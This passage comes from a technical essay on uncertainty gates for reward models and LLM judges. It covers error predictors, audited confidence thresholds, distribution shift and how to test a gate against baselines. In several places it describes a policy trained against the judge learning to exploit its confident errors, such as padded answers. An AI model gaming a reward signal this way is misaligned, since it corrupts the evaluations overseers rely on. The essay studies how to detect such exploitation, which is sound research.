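|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longer response accurate | 90% | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| Longer response inaccurate | 10% | 0.50 | 0.09 | 0.41 |

An error predictor that takes the text as input might learn to separate these two rows, and a gate could then withhold the right judgments. A predictor that uses only length would assign both rows their average difference of 0.10, the same number the repeated labels gave. So the error predictor needs some input that the reward model does not use, such as the result of a fact check or the features of a different language model.

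When no noise estimate is available, Lahlou and colleagues suggest using the predicted loss as a cautious substitute for epistemic uncertainty, suitable for ranking inputs when noise varies little between them. In preference data, noise varies a great deal. For an evenly split pair, a prediction of 50% is perfect but has an expected squared loss of 0.25. A prediction of 70% where the truth is 95% could be improved, yet its expected loss is only 0.11. A gate that buys labels where the predicted loss is highest would select the evenly split pair, even though its prediction can't be improved.

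The method also gives the older scores, distance and disagreement, a more defensible role. Lahlou and colleagues found that when the main model keeps changing as new data arrives, the input alone was not enough to predict its errors. They therefore also gave the error predictor measures of how densely the training data covered the input and how much a set of models disagreed about it. The predictor learns from audits how these scores relate to error, whereas a conventional gate assumes the relationship. Each new batch of audited examples also provides fresh errors, as long as they are recorded before the model is retrained on that batch.

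An error predictor can also be wrong, and it is trained only on the errors that the auditors found. The detector that Gorbett and colleagues trained on shared errors did much worse on unfamiliar data sets. But a further audit can test its predictions.

### A threshold with a guarantee

Audits can also set the gate's threshold. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung et al.) uses about 500 human-labelled judgments to do this. Its procedure starts from the strictest confidence threshold and loosens it step by step. At each step, it counts the accepted verdicts that differ from the human labels and computes the highest true error rate reasonably compatible with that count. It stops before this upper bound exceeds the user's limit.

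Suppose the limit is 10% and the user accepts a 10% chance that the procedure fails.

| Accepted verdicts | Errors among them | Observed error rate | Upper bound | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 | 4% | 7.8% | Yes |
| 200 | 12 | 6% | 8.8% | Yes |
| 300 | 24 | 8% | 10.4% | No |

The procedure keeps the threshold that accepted 200, even though the observed error rate at 300 is also below 10%. On pairs of text summaries with a target of 90% agreement, the procedure met the target in 90.8% of 1,000 random splits of the data. When Jung and colleagues instead used the loosest threshold whose observed error rate met the target, with GPT-4 as the judge, the target was met in only 47.5% of splits. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* likewise notes that thresholds developers choose by hand or tune on a validation set carry no formal guarantee for the accepted verdicts.

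The guarantee doesn't require a split, or even a good uncertainty score. *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement* aims to improve confidence estimates, which mainly lets the gate accept more verdicts.

Jung and colleagues collected several human labels per pair and found that people agreed with the majority 81.5% of the time on pairs the gate withheld and 90.2% on pairs it accepted. The two groups did not differ significantly in the relative length of the responses or in how many words they shared, so the gate was mainly withholding contested pairs. This is only partly reassuring for a developer who wants to find confident mistakes on pairs that people find easy.

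The guarantee also covers only agreement with the majority of annotators, so it does not rule out mistakes that most annotators share. *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (2026), which offers similar guarantees, says that they do not certify that a verdict is correct and that human oversight remains important when the stakes are high.

### What fails when the inputs shift

The threshold guarantee assumes that new judgments come from the same distribution as the audited ones. Suppose 95% of accepted judgments concern ordinary answers and are wrong 5% of the time, while the other 5% concern padded answers and are wrong 60% of the time. The overall error rate is 7.75%, within a limit of 10%. If policy training then raises the padded share of accepted judgments to 30%, the error rate rises to 21.5%. The guarantee no longer applies, even though the threshold and the judge's error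 rate on each kind of answer haven't changed.

Repeated labels have the same weakness, because they also describe a group's average. In the length example, 20% of the longer responses were inaccurate. If the policy raises that share to 60%, the true squared error rises from 0.10 to 0.26, but the estimate stays at 0.10 until someone collects new labels.

Jung and colleagues tested one kind of shift by setting the threshold on outputs from some chatbots and applying it to outputs from others. The threshold still met the target in more than 90% of runs, with slightly lower coverage. This is encouraging for someone who compares chatbots, but none of these chatbots had learned to exploit the judge, so the result is only weak evidence of how the threshold would perform on a policy trained against the judge.

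### A comparison that any gate should pass

One can test whether a gate finds errors, whatever its score is supposed to measure. For example, the gate might flag 200 judgments from an audited set of 1,000 that contains 120 wrong ones.

| Gate | Errors flagged | Errors among the 800 kept | Error rate of those kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 24 | 96 | 12% |
| Gate under test | 48 | 72 | 9% |
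| Perfect gate | 120 | 0 | 0% |

The gate under test finds twice as many errors as chance would, but it also flags 152 correct judgments and misses 60% of the errors. Whether that is good enough depends on what happens to the flagged judgments. Sending them all to a stronger judge reduces total errors only if that judge is wrong on less than 24% of them. If it is wrong on 10%, the total falls from 120 to 92. If it is wrong on 30%, the total rises to 132.

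Random choice is the lowest bar. A gate should also beat the following rules at the same number of flags:

- **The plain margin.** This flags the pairs with the closest scores.
- **Total uncertainty.** If the epistemic part finds no more errors than the total, the split has added nothing to error detection. For a single reward model this rule gives the same order as the margin, so the comparison is informative only for an ensemble or another method that averages several predictions.
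- **Response length.** If flagging the longest responses works as well, the uncertainty score may be an expensive way of measuring length.

A small difference in how many errors two rules catch is weak evidence that one is better. Suppose the gate catches 48 errors and the margin catches 45, with 15 caught only by the gate and 12 only by the margin. The difference of 3 has a standard error of about 5, and would be of borderline significance even with ten times as many judgments in the same proportions. We would rather see the two scores combined, or the gate's score tested among pairs with similar margins, where it should still find errors if it adds information.

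Testing at a single threshold can also mislead, so it is better to plot the error rate of the kept judgments against the share kept. In the invented example below, the gate has the lower error rate if the developer can withhold a fifth of the judgments, but the margin does if they can withhold half.

| Share kept | Error rate, random | Error rate, gate | Error rate, margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 12% | 12% | 12% |
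| 80% | 12% | 9% | 9.4% |
| 50% | 12% | 6% | 4% |

The audit needs several labels per pair so that disagreement among annotators isn't counted as reward model error. If 60% of people prefer A and the reward model correctly picks A, a single annotator will contradict it 40% of the time. A gate that flags contested pairs would then seem to catch mistakes. Taking the majority of five annotators still leaves a 32% chance of a false error on such a pair, so it makes sense to report results separately for pairs with a clear majority. Tasks with an answer key, such as mathematics problems or code with tests, avoid this problem but can't show how a gate behaves when people disagree.

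Easy pairs distort the comparison in the other direction. If we added 1,000 pairs that the reward model always judges correctly and with low uncertainty, a random choice of 200 would catch only 12 errors on average, while the gate would still catch 48. Its advantage would grow from double to fourfold, although it would be no better on the original pairs. Landesberg observed this effect with an LLM judge. Adding deliberately bad responses to the test raised the correlation between the judge's scores and the reference scores from 0.47 to 0.82, although the judge was no better at choosing between similar responses. The responses in each test pair should therefore be as close in quality as those in the pairs the gate will be used on.

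The comparison should also include the cost of the score. Landesberg recommends estimating uncertainty explicitly only where the extra cost is justified, and considers random choice a strong baseline when the stakes are low.

### Repeating the test on the policy's responses

If a gate passes on familiar data, the developer should repeat the comparison on new subjects, responses from other language models, different annotators, and style changes that preserve the content. They should report each result separately, since a good average can hide a complete failure on one kind of shift. They should also keep the same threshold, because nobody will be able to choose a new one for a shift they haven't noticed.

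The most important test is to audit both the flagged and the unflagged reward judgments on responses from the policy that trained against the gated reward. Auditing only the flagged judgments shows how many flags were unnecessary, but it misses the confident errors that the policy has learned to exploit.

Such errors can be rare at first. If they affect one accepted judgment in a thousand, a random audit of 300 has only a 26% chance of including one, and a 95% chance requires about 3,000. A developer could split a limited budget between a random sample, to estimate the overall error rate, and the highest-scoring responses that passed the gate. Exploited errors should be most common among those responses because training favours whatever scores highly. The audit has to be repeated at several points during training because the policy keeps changing. Repeating it also shows whether the gate's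 advantage over the plain margin is shrinking.
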